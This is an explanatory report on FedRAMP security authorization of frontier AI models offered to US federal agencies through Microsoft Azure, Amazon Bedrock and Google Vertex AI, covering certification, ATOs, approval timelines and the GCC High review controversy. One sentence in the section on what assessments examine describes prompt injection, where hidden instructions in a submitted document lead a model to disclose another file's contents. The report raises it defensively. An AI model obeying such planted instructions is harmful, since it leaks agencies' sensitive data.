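# FedRAMP authorization of frontier AI models offered through Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds

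## What FedRAMP certifies and how an AI model comes to be covered

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the United States government's program for assessing the security of commercial cloud services. An agency that wants to put government information into such a service generally needs one that has passed FedRAMP's process, and many agencies can rely on the same assessment. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run in data centers and are used over a network, so for a federal agency they are cloud services like any other. From 2023, most of them reached agencies through three large cloud companies that had already taken their clouds through the process: OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and Google's Gemini through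 Vertex AI. In these hosted model services, the customer sends text or files to a model that the cloud company runs and receives the model's output.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets agency management policy, created FedRAMP by memorandum in December 2011, when agencies were mostly renting servers and storage. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The law, which begins with the U.S. Code's *§ 3607. Definitions*, limits FedRAMP to services that process unclassified information and lapses in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), an OMB memorandum usually cited as M-24-15, set the program's scope. It covers any cloud service that creates,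 collects, processes, stores or maintains federal information on an agency's behalf, but excludes, for example, search engines and systems that a single agency runs for its own use.

### Certification and authorization to operate

To get a service certified, a cloud company documents how it secures the service and usually hires an independent assessor, accredited by GSA, to check. Until 2026 these assessors were called third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs; FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* now calls them independent assessment services. According to the definitions FedRAMP (2026) publishes with its rules, it dropped the old name partly because the same firms also use it when they sell advice to other cloud companies. FedRAMP itself makes the final assessment, and the independent assessment is typically repeated every year.

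The statute defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service has completed the FedRAMP process. Young adds that it "is not an endorsement of a product or service". The U.S. Code's *§ 3613. Roles and responsibilities of agencies* still requires an agency to presume that the existing assessment is adequate for its own decision. The agency can depart from that presumption if its head finds a "demonstrable need" for more security, or if the agency finds the documents seriously deficient and records why.

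The agency's own decision is the authorization to operate (ATO), in which a senior official accepts the risk of running a particular system with particular data in a particular configuration. FedRAMP tells agencies never to issue an ATO for a cloud service alone, but to authorize their own information system, which uses the cloud service as an outside component. Two agencies can therefore reach different decisions from the same certification documents. For example, a leak would do much more harm to an agency that summarizes medical claims than to one that summarizes press releases.

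For years many people confused the two decisions, partly because both had "authorization" in the name. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, took a FedRAMP authorization for a "blanket risk acceptance" covering the whole government. The program changed its vocabulary for that reason. According to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026), it switched the names in its public Marketplace of services on May 4, 2026, and the rules behind them took effect on July 4.

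| Until mid-2026 | Since mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | FedRAMP certification |
| No equivalent | Class A (new entry level) |
| Low | Class B |
| Moderate | Class C |
| High | Class D |

The levels changed to classes for a related reason. Strictly, Low, Moderate and High categorize an agency's own system by how much harm would follow if its information leaked, were corrupted or became unavailable, and each agency has to make that judgment itself. A class describes how much assurance the cloud company provides about its service. The old names still appear in much vendor documentation. The Defense Department also keeps a separate scale of Impact Levels (IL), on which IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers data up to Secret. Announcements about AI models often cite both scales.

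### The boundary, and two kinds of inheritance

FedRAMP certifies a defined offering, not a company or everything it sells. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to draw the offering's boundary around every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Federal customer data means what the agency and its users put into the service. For a hosted model, that includes prompts and uploaded documents, but not the telemetry and account records that the provider generates. Software that an agency installs on its own machines is outside the boundary. If the service depends on a third party's resources, the provider must document how it uses them and how it limits the risk to agency data.

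A large cloud company offers many services, only some of them inside the boundary. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs ordinary commercial regions and two separate government regions, together called GovCloud, for public bodies and regulated firms. As of November 2026, AWS listed Bedrock at Class C in its eastern and western US commercial regions and at Class D in GovCloud. It listed Amazon Q Business, its AI assistant for office work, only at Class C.

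People in the field say that an AI model "inherits" its host's approval, but they also use "inherits" for something different that an agency does.

Whether a model is covered depends mostly on where it runs. When Amazon adds Claude to Bedrock, it deploys the model in its own accounts, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that the model's developer has no access to those accounts. An agency's documents therefore go to Amazon's machines, not Anthropic's. This makes Amazon the provider responsible to FedRAMP, and the model a component inside Amazon's boundary. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) accurately states that Claude had approval for this kind of work "through Amazon Bedrock". That approval does not establish whether Claude is covered on Anthropic's own website or API, which are different services on different infrastructure.

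Models on Amazon's cloud are not covered automatically either. Amazon generally treats the ordinary features of a certified service as in scope unless it excludes them, but it keeps a separate record for models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists each model, with one column for the commercial regions and another for GovCloud. In one version of the table, not every Claude model was marked in both columns.

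An agency that builds on a certified service can reuse its security controls, which is called inheritance. Federal systems have to meet a catalog of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known as SP 800-53, that ranges from door locks to password rules. If the host already operates a control and an assessor has checked it, the agency can cite that work. According to *Compliance & Controls*, a guide from the government-run hosting platform Cloud.gov, an agency building on that platform can inherit over 60% of the controls. The guide separates controls that the platform handles entirely from those it shares with the customer. The proportion will differ for other hosts and applications, and the agency must still build and test the remaining controls. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, describes each FedRAMP boundary as enclosing only the cloud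 service and sitting inside the boundary of the agency's system, which may contain several such services.

### Adding a service under the older procedure

Providers keep adding services to a certified cloud, so the rules for widening its boundary mattered a great deal for AI. For most of the period in which models first reached agencies, a company needed permission to make a significant change, which FedRAMP, using NIST's definition, describes as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Adding a new service would ordinarily meet that definition. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* traces the written policy to 2018.

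FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which the program now keeps for reference only, describes how a company got a significant change approved. The company first met the agency's authorizing official and presented an analysis of the security impact. If they agreed that the change went beyond routine maintenance, the company wrote a significant change request, giving the reason for the change, its effect on customers, the timetable and the name of an assessor. The assessor drew up a test plan. The official then reviewed the request and the plan, and had to give approval before the company could make the change. Afterward, the assessor tested the change and reported the results, and the official decided whether to accept the change. If the official rejected it, the company had to fix the problem or roll the change back.

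The company also had to give 30 days' notice when it asked for approval, according to National Law Review's *FedRAMP 20x* (2025), and an agency could suspend or revoke its authorization if the company skipped the request.

The final version of the procedure mentioned AI directly. A new AI capability that handled federal data in a new way, for instance by training on it or by bringing in another company's service, counted as "transformative", the heaviest kind of change. Adding a model to an AI service already inside the boundary, without exposing data to any new service, was "adaptive" and got a lighter review. Both kinds of change needed approval in advance. Getting Bedrock or Azure OpenAI into the boundary was harder than adding each later model.

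The need for permission also helps explain why government regions exist. A company that must ask before changing the version its government customers use has a good reason to keep that version separate, so that it can update the commercial one without waiting. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the requirement one of the largest historical incentives for separate government versions, and announces that providers can give notice of changes instead of requesting permission.

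### A worked example: summarizing documents with Claude

Suppose an agency builds a small web application in GovCloud that summarizes long case files for its staff by sending each file to Claude through Bedrock. The application does not need its own FedRAMP certification, because M-24-15 excludes systems that only one agency uses. It does need an ATO, and Amazon and the agency split the work for that ATO.

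Amazon supplies the lower layers. AWS's *Shared responsibility* describes the usual split on a rented server, where Amazon looks after the building, hardware and virtualization software, and the customer patches the operating system. Bedrock customers don't patch the operating system either, because Amazon runs the machines that serve the model. In a promotional post about GovCloud, AWS lists these features: US citizens operating the regions on US soil, hardware isolation for the model servers, validated encryption, and a design that prevents both Amazon's staff and the model's developer from reading prompts or outputs. For each of these, the agency can cite Amazon's certification documents instead of doing its own testing.

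Amazon's technical guides are slightly less absolute than its marketing. In the GovCloud guide, AWS says that some customer-defined metadata about custom models may leave the GovCloud regions when a customer asks for help with a fault. The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows for storing or reviewing inputs and outputs in "certain limited circumstances", subject to terms that vary by model. The agency's reviewers would want to know which terms apply to their chosen Claude model in their region.

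Several controls are shared, meaning Amazon provides the mechanism and the agency has to set it up. Encryption is shared if the agency chooses to manage its own keys. Bedrock supports private connections that keep traffic off the public internet, but the agency must configure them. Bedrock also has filters that can redact personal details or block topics, but the agency must choose which details and topics.

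AWS advises customers to log model calls, and the log can capture each call's full input and output. The agency has to turn logging on, send the records to its own monitoring system, decide how long to keep them and have someone review them. Because the log may contain whole case files, it needs the same protection as those files.

The agency alone is responsible for the rest. It decides who may use the tool and links access to its own identity system, so that departing employees lose access. To decide which files staff may submit, it categorizes the information, checks privacy and records rules, and writes down what may not be submitted. It trains staff and decides how they will check a summary against the original before acting on it, since nothing in Amazon's package does that for them. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* puts these decisions first and warns agencies against starting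 by copying the provider's controls. The agency then configures the tool, tests and documents its own part, and presents the remaining risk to the official who signs the ATO.

### Four questions inside "FedRAMP approved"

Vendors and officials both use "FedRAMP approved" loosely. For the case-file tool the phrase could be an answer to any of these:

1. Is the model offered in that region? Amazon publishes a list of which models run where. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024) announced those two models in GovCloud's western region on October 31, 2024.
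2. Is the model inside the certification? Amazon keeps a different list for this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) gave the news for the same two models on May 23, 2025, almost seven months after customers could first call them in GovCloud.
3. Has the agency issued an ATO? Under the rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) publishes, an agency must complete one for any system that uses a certified service. AWS tells its government customers the same.
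4. May the agency buy it? A certification is not a contract, and neither is an ATO. The agency still needs money, a lawful way to purchase, and a supplier that no rule or order bars it from using. FedRAMP reminds agencies that even a short pilot does not waive acquisition requirements.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Certification can also vary by feature within a single product. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists features that are available in a customer's project but fall outside the authorization. Administrators can switch off some of them. For those they can't switch off, Google recommends a risk assessment and training staff not to use them. Google also distinguishes the models it offers ready-made, including Claude, from third-party models that customers deploy themselves. For models that customers deploy, Google maintains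 authorization for the serving infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for making sure the model meets the requirements.

### What the assessment examines

AWS states in a footnote to Bedrock's entry on its list of certified services that the certification for the models Bedrock serves includes "secure transmission, execution environment, access controls, encryption, and monitoring capabilities". All five concern the system around the model. An assessor working to that list would check whether an outsider can intercept a prompt or one customer can reach another's data, but not whether Claude summarizes a case file correctly.

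That fits FedRAMP's purpose, which is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of federal data. If the model leaves a key date out of a summary, the original file is still intact, private and available. A model running inside a Class D boundary could be unreliable, or treat one group of claimants worse than another, without violating any of the controls in Amazon's footnote. Some cases are harder to classify. Hidden instructions in a submitted document might lead the model to reveal something from another file, in which case a weakness in the model's behavior would cause a data leak. The agency would do well to test for that itself.

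A separate policy, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, makes the agency using an AI responsible for testing its accuracy, bias and behavior. The policy's minimum requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, broadly those in which an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a serious effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, the agency must test the AI before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it in use and maintain human oversight. The case-file tool is probably not high-impact if it only helps a clerk find the right page. If an official reads the summary in place of the file and then denies someone a benefit, the use is very likely high-impact, and Bedrock's certification would not count toward the required tests.

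## 2023 and 2024: Azure OpenAI, Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock are authorized

Between August 2023 and September 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each added a hosted model service to an authorized cloud. None of them obtained FedRAMP authorization for a model by itself. The last column of the table below lists the models each company named at the time.

| Date | Service | Cloud | Approval | Models named |
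|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2023 | Azure OpenAI | Azure commercial | FedRAMP High | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, DALL-E |
| Early 2024 | Azure OpenAI | Azure Government | None yet; the service opens | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | Vertex AI | Google's commercial cloud | FedRAMP High | None |
| About August 1, 2024 | Amazon Bedrock | GovCloud (US-West) | FedRAMP High | None |
| August 12, 2024 | Azure OpenAI | Azure Government | FedRAMP High | GPT-4o |
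| By September 3, 2024 | Azure OpenAI | Azure Government | IL4 and IL5 | GPT-4o |

### Azure OpenAI in three steps

Microsoft began with its commercial cloud, which already had a High authorization from the Joint Authorization Board. The board had representatives from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. As Microsoft explains to its public-sector customers, a cloud company could seek authorization from the board instead of going through a single agency. This authorization was called "provisional" because each agency still had to issue its own ATO. A new FedRAMP board replaced the Joint Authorization Board in 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Google Cloud obtains FedRAMP High certification for more than 100 services*.

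On August 1, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that the board had approved Azure OpenAI as a service within the commercial cloud's authorization. Agencies with accounts in Azure Government, Microsoft's separate government regions, could already reach the models through a link to the commercial cloud, but the service had no FedRAMP High authorization for agencies that required one. After the approval, those agencies could build GPT-4 into their own applications and cite the board's decision in their ATOs. The models still ran in the commercial cloud, so an agency that kept its files in Azure Government had to send them there, and Microsoft published instructions for connecting the two securely. The approval was less useful to the military because, according to Microsoft's list of what each authorization covers, the commercial cloud is authorized only for IL2, the lowest of the Defense Department's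 levels.

Azure OpenAI became available in Azure Government in early 2024. A Microsoft executive said in FedScoop's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI service available in government cloud platform* that more than 100 agencies had already deployed it in the commercial cloud, and that most of them wanted it in the government one. One early user was the National Library of Medicine, which was building a tool to match patients with clinical trials. Agencies could now use the models without sending their data out of the government regions, but the government version did not yet have FedRAMP High authorization. Microsoft was only then submitting it for High, IL4 and IL5. For some months, the government version therefore had weaker formal approval than the commercial one, even though it was more isolated. An agency with medical or law enforcement records could use the authorized commercial service or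 wait for the government version to be authorized.

On August 12, 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (2024) announced that Azure Government's FedRAMP High authorization now covered Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio. Agencies could use the service for high-impact data within their existing Azure Government accounts. In a note added on September 3, Microsoft reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency had also approved the service at IL4 and IL5, which opened it to sensitive but unclassified military work. Approval at IL6 followed in April 2025, according to Microsoft (2025).

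None of this produced a new FedRAMP listing for OpenAI's models. The Marketplace entry that covers them, *Azure Government (includes Dynamics 365)*, gives its certification date as April 29, 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It lists 68 agency authorizations, and any of those agencies may have signed before the package included any generative AI.

### Google and Amazon

Google's approval in May 2024 was much broader, covering more than 100 services, including Vertex AI. Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI (GPT-4o) Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval* quotes Google's description, which lists translation, speech-to-text, document understanding and "multi-modal capabilities", but not Gemini.

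All of these services ran in Google's ordinary commercial cloud. In FedScoop's *Google earns FedRAMP High authorization for more than 100 additional commercial services*, Leigh Palmer of Google Public Sector said that Google separates government data by encryption instead of putting it on separate hardware. Palmer argued that a physically separate government cloud has trouble keeping up with the commercial one, and that AI needs so much computing power that a commercial cloud would be cheaper. Google was competing with Microsoft and Amazon, but Azure's record supports the claim that government clouds lag, since High authorization reached Azure Government a year after the commercial cloud. Google, however, was still working to bring more services up to IL5.

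Amazon announced High authorization for Bedrock around August 1, 2024, but only for GovCloud's western region, according to AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization*. Bedrock sells access to models from several developers, and Amazon did not say which of them the approval covered. Virtualization Review quotes the announcement as promising agencies "fully managed large language models (LLMs) and other foundation models". The August approval put the Bedrock service inside the authorization boundary, but Amazon did not announce approval of named Claude and Llama models until 2025.

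### A faster queue for generative AI

These approvals all went to companies with large authorized clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such cloud of their own, and in June 2024 FedRAMP created a procedure that might have helped them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for it. Until then FedRAMP had handled applications in the order they arrived. Under the new framework, it would move up to twelve AI services to the front, about three of each kind:

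- chat interfaces
- tools for writing and debugging code
- image generators that work from a written prompt
- general-purpose programming interfaces (APIs) that let developers build the other three into their own systems

The prioritized services would still face the same evaluation as other services, according to FedScoop's *GSA prioritizes generative AI in FedRAMP authorizations under new framework*. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, acknowledged the effect on other applicants: "Prioritizing something means that other things are prioritized less."

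To qualify, a company had to show demand for its product. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) set a minimum of three points, counted like this:

| Kind of demand | Points each | Most that count |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal customer | 1 | No limit |
| Authorized cloud service that uses the product | 0.5 | 4 |
| Potential customer | 0.25 | 8 |

A company needed at least one current federal customer, and three were enough by themselves. A company with only one could make up for the other two with four authorized cloud services that used its product, or with eight potential customers. Potential customers included state governments already using the product and agencies that had recently asked for bids on something similar. Two parts of one department, such as CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, counted separately, but two contracts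 with the same agency counted once. If too many companies qualified, those with the most demand went first.

The definition of a current customer included any agency willing to partner with the company to get it authorized, even if that agency had bought nothing yet. A lab could therefore apply without any federal sales if it had one willing agency and enough interest elsewhere.

In return, the lab got an earlier place in FedRAMP's own queue. It still had to secure and document a complete service, pay for an assessment and find an agency to work with. FedRAMP stated that the framework would not affect how partner agencies set their own priorities, so an agency could still take as long as it wanted. For a lab whose models Microsoft or Amazon already hosted, the earlier place saved a modest amount of time on a large job, most of which the host had already done.

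Applications for the first round closed on August 31, 2024, and GSA was due to name its choices by September 30. It is unclear whether the framework led to any authorization.

### How FedRAMP approved GCC High

A model that relies on its host's authorization also depends on how well FedRAMP reviewed the host. The best-documented failure of such a review concerns another Microsoft product, Office 365 Government Community Cloud High (GCC High). It provides email, meetings and other office services to agencies and defense contractors with sensitive data. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of GCC High's approval, based on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

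The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and Microsoft's application reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how information moves between servers and where encryption protects it. Microsoft objected that producing them for every service was too hard, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. A former reviewer told ProPublica that, months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the route encryption began and ended. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

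Microsoft had hired two outside assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to the same former reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP that they also could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and it stands by its recommendation of GCC High. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. The staff had put in 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, and they still did not have the diagrams. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. The department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, supported him. (Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025, and says that this had nothing to do with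 the approval.)

Bergin's argument had some merit, because FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors, and a program built on reusing assessments loses much of its purpose if it repeats them all. But if the assessors did tell FedRAMP privately that they could not see enough, FedRAMP had no complete assessment to accept.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. The team managed to review only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found what it called fundamental problems in both vulnerability scanning and the speed of fixes. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It also warned that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High, and concluded that approval with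 conditions was the "better value". FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024, and attached a report that described its deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had never received the team's criticisms. Bergin blamed the dispute over diagrams on FedRAMP, which he said had no standard for drawing them, but he called the 2024 findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him. Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft vice president, called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive" in *Built on Trust*, the company's public reply. Lorimer also pointed out that long exchanges are normal for a system of this size, and that FedRAMP often authorizes services with a list of remaining problems to fix. Both points are fair, but the reply does not address the missing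 diagrams or explain how a review that reached only two services could have been exhaustive.

GSA did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, but said that the program had since strengthened its oversight and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. That seems to conflict with OMB's M-24-15, which called for an expert program able to "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud companies. This narrower role also leaves more of the work of judging security to agencies, which often lack the staff for it.

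### Whether Azure OpenAI is part of GCC High

As far as Microsoft's own documents show, Azure Government's FedRAMP authorization does not cover GCC High. Microsoft lists Azure OpenAI among the services of its commercial cloud and of Azure Government, but for GCC High the same document points to a different Marketplace entry. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024), a Microsoft post updated in 2025, also treats Office 365 GCC High and Azure Government as having separate bodies of evidence.

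The name "GCC High" can cause confusion because Microsoft also uses it for a version of Dynamics 365, its business software, which Microsoft says does fall under Azure Government's authorization. In a comment under the August 2024 announcement, a Microsoft employee described the office version of GCC High as "tied to" Azure Government. Despite that connection, the reviewers' findings were about Exchange Online and Teams, not Azure OpenAI. ProPublica did not report that anyone at FedRAMP had similar doubts about Azure OpenAI, Vertex AI or Bedrock. The findings are more relevant to the AI features that Microsoft builds into Office, because those features work on the mail and documents that GCC High holds.

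Some practices cross authorization boundaries. Microsoft had used engineers based in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High, even though the Justice Department barred non-citizens from such work. A Justice Department employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of this from its earlier investigation. Microsoft says it had informed the department before 2020, but concedes that GCC High's written security plan did not mention foreign engineers. It has since ended the practice. An agency reviewing one Microsoft package for signs of trouble would benefit from checking what has become public about the others.

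### Approvals that rest on a host

GCC High was so hard for FedRAMP to refuse because it was already in wide use. Azure OpenAI also had many federal users before FedRAMP approved it in Azure Government, but reviewers were probably under less pressure. Those agencies were using the commercial version, which already had its High authorization, and could have kept using it if FedRAMP had not approved the government version.

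The larger worry is that later reviews rely on a weak approval. When a host adds a model, reviewers focus on the change and treat the rest of the cloud as already assessed. If the first reviewers never found out where data travels unencrypted, no one will normally go back to check. The agency is also unlikely to catch the gap, because the law requires it to presume that the existing assessment is adequate.

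FedRAMP also has few people to go back and check. By March 2026 it had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. In an April 2026 ProPublica article on the lessons for AI, former employees described it as little more than a rubber stamp, which GSA disputes. People who left after deep cuts may judge the agency harshly, but nobody disputes the staffing figures. With so few staff, FedRAMP depends heavily on assessors paid by the cloud companies.

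Agencies can do some of this checking themselves. According to Lorimer, their chief information officers can get Microsoft's complete package for GCC High through FedRAMP. Agencies can also ask for the equivalent documents for the cloud that hosts their model. They could start by requesting a diagram that shows a prompt's route through the service and the encryption at each step.

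## 2025: Claude and Gemini are approved, and why agencies used the large clouds

Google and Amazon did not say which Gemini or Claude models were covered when they announced their 2024 approvals. Three announcements in spring 2025 were more specific.

| Announced | Host | Approval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2025 | Vertex AI | FedRAMP High | Gemini family |
| April 2, 2025 | Vertex AI | FedRAMP High, IL2 | Claude family, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
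| May 23, 2025 | Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and 70B |

Vertex AI is Google's platform for building with AI, and Google had counted it among its approved services since May 2024. In March 2025, *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High* (Gupta and Rison, 2025) reported that FedRAMP High now covered the part of the platform that serves Gemini, as well as a search product that agencies can use to search their own documents. Gupta and Rison also described two federal users. The State Department had added the search product and a Gemini chatbot to its travel website. The National Archives was using Gemini to search part of its records, with separate tools to redact sensitive data. The State Department's website mostly provides public information, so that example is weak evidence of demand for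 High-level protection.

Thirteen days later, Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* (2025) announced that Claude had been approved at the same level. The approval covered every Claude model on offer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's most capable model. Agencies had to reach the models through Assured Workloads, Google's extra controls for government customers.

Amazon's approval in May was at a higher level on the Defense Department's scale but covered older models. In *Accelerating government innovation*, AWS called itself the first cloud provider with FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 for Claude and Meta's Llama. That is true only of the combination, since Claude had reached FedRAMP High on Google's cloud seven weeks earlier.

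### Bedrock's models came later than Bedrock

For almost seven months before the May announcement, agencies could use the two Claude models in Bedrock, which was already authorized, without any announcement that the authorization covered them. Amazon may have been slow to publicize the decision, but AWS wrote in May that the models "are now" approved, which suggests that the decision was recent. Google's sequence was similar: the platform was approved in 2024 and its generative part in 2025. In both cases, an agency that checked only the name of the service could have been wrong about what was approved.

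Amazon's status page for Bedrock lets agencies check individual models. As of May 2026, it listed 41 models from seven developers. Nine were versions of Claude, which had 13 of a possible 18 marks across the page's two columns. Mistral's six models had six of a possible 12. The two Claude and two Llama 3 models from the May 2025 announcement have High approval in GovCloud.

The page lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 in separate rows, and the May 2025 announcement covered only the first. An agency that tested its application on one version but cited the other's approval would have a gap in its ATO documents.

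### How long three models took

| Model | Public release | Approval announced | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in Azure Government | May 13, 2024 | August 12, 2024 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 in GovCloud | June 20, 2024 | May 23, 2025 | 337 |
| Claude 3 Haiku in GovCloud | March 13, 2024 | May 23, 2025 | 436 |

The length of the delay for GPT-4o is uncertain. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the FedRAMP High approval to September 2024, not August, which would make the delay at least 111 days.

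These cases don't show a trend. The two Claude models share an approval date, so Haiku's delay is 99 days longer only because Anthropic released it 99 days earlier. The cases therefore include only two separate approvals, which involve different companies, and their dates come from announcements rather than the decisions themselves. GPT-4o was also approved when its whole service in Azure Government first received High approval, while the Claude models joined a service that already had it.

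The delay for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had two parts. Amazon took 133 days to offer the model in GovCloud and announced its approval 204 days later. Only the second part could be due to the approval process, and some of it may have been Amazon's own preparation. Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's approval on Vertex AI, which runs in Google's commercial cloud, 37 days after the model's release. Separate government regions probably account for some of the difference, as Google had argued in 2024, but one model on one cloud is too little evidence to tell how much.

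### Where agencies ran their models

Federal use of generative AI was growing quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared the AI use lists that agencies must submit each year. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. More than half of the 282 were still being planned or developed, and 61% supported internal work such as drafting and summarizing. The lists leave out the Defense Department, which is exempt. For 2025, Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 3,611 AI uses of all kinds at 56 agencies, about twice the previous year's total.

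There seems to be no published count of these uses by host cloud. Evidence from individual tools suggests that most agencies probably reached frontier models through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but nobody can prove this from the inventories.

The clearest case is ChatCDC, a chatbot at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to HHS's inventory entry, *ChatCDC*, the tool runs on Azure OpenAI and started in October 2023, two months after Azure OpenAI got FedRAMP High authorization in Azure's commercial cloud.

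The State Department's StateChat runs on an additional layer, the data platform Foundry from the software company Palantir, according to the department's *Brand Name Justification* (2025), which explains why it wanted to buy from Palantir without open competition. StateChat had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, ExecutiveGov reported.

GSA opened its own platform, USAi, to other agencies in August 2025. According to FedScoop, it started with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which agencies could compare. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* says the agency runs the models on "FedRAMP-authorized infrastructure providers" but doesn't name them. This is good evidence for the hosted route, because GSA could choose among all the leading labs and still put their models on infrastructure FedRAMP had already authorized.

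In *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce (2024) announced a chatbot for about 19,000 headquarters staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but it is unclear which cloud hosts it.

Treasury is a clear exception. The department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) describes using ChatGPT Enterprise directly from OpenAI, inside Treasury's own boundary. Staff may use it with all but the most sensitive data.

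### Why the hosted route came first

The best-supported reason agencies used the large clouds is that the labs had no High authorization of their own. FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no independent FedRAMP authorization at any level in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, published that January, said the company was still working toward Moderate and High for ChatGPT Enterprise. An agency that required FedRAMP High for its data therefore had to get the models through a cloud provider. Even after OpenAI's products reached Moderate (now Class C) in 2026, OpenAI continued to offer versions on Azure and GovCloud for more sensitive work.

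Anthropic went through other companies even to offer its own Claude application to agencies. In April 2025 it joined FedStart, a Palantir program that lets other companies offer software under Palantir's authorizations. FedScoop reported that this would make the application available at FedRAMP High and IL5, hosted on Google Cloud. Anthropic had also shown interest in getting its own authorization, but FedStart was available sooner.

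Using a large cloud also meant that the labs did not have to find an agency to sponsor them, because models added to Azure or Bedrock needed no new sponsor. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) called the "time-consuming and expensive" authorization process one of the biggest hurdles to federal AI adoption, and listed the sponsor requirement among those GSA was removing. But a lack of willing agencies does not explain OpenAI's position very well, since GSA was preparing an ATO for ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2025 and other agencies were working on theirs.

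Time and cost were probably bigger obstacles than sponsorship. Officials at GSA, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that waiting for FedRAMP authorizations had delayed their purchases of generative AI. GAO did not separate the labs' own products from hosted ones, so some of the delays may have involved hosted products. GAO also said delays can be worse when a provider doesn't know federal purchasing rules. That would favor the large clouds. FedScoop reported that the 2024 framework for moving AI services up FedRAMP's queue effectively ended in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it.

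Agencies also had existing ATOs and contracts for the large clouds. AWS promised that agencies could build and run their applications in one approved environment and save months of security work. However, StateChat's own High-level ATO took a year, according to ExecutiveGov, even though it ran on an established platform. Later tools may face less of a burden. StateChat apparently opened to the whole State Department around September 2024, while FedRAMP's Marketplace entry for *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* dates that cloud's certification to November, so State may have had less finished assessment work to reuse.

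The argument about contracts is stronger. The State Department said its buildings, medical and crisis-response offices were already using Foundry, and that a single purchasing agreement could cover their work and StateChat. Buying directly from a lab would have required another procurement.

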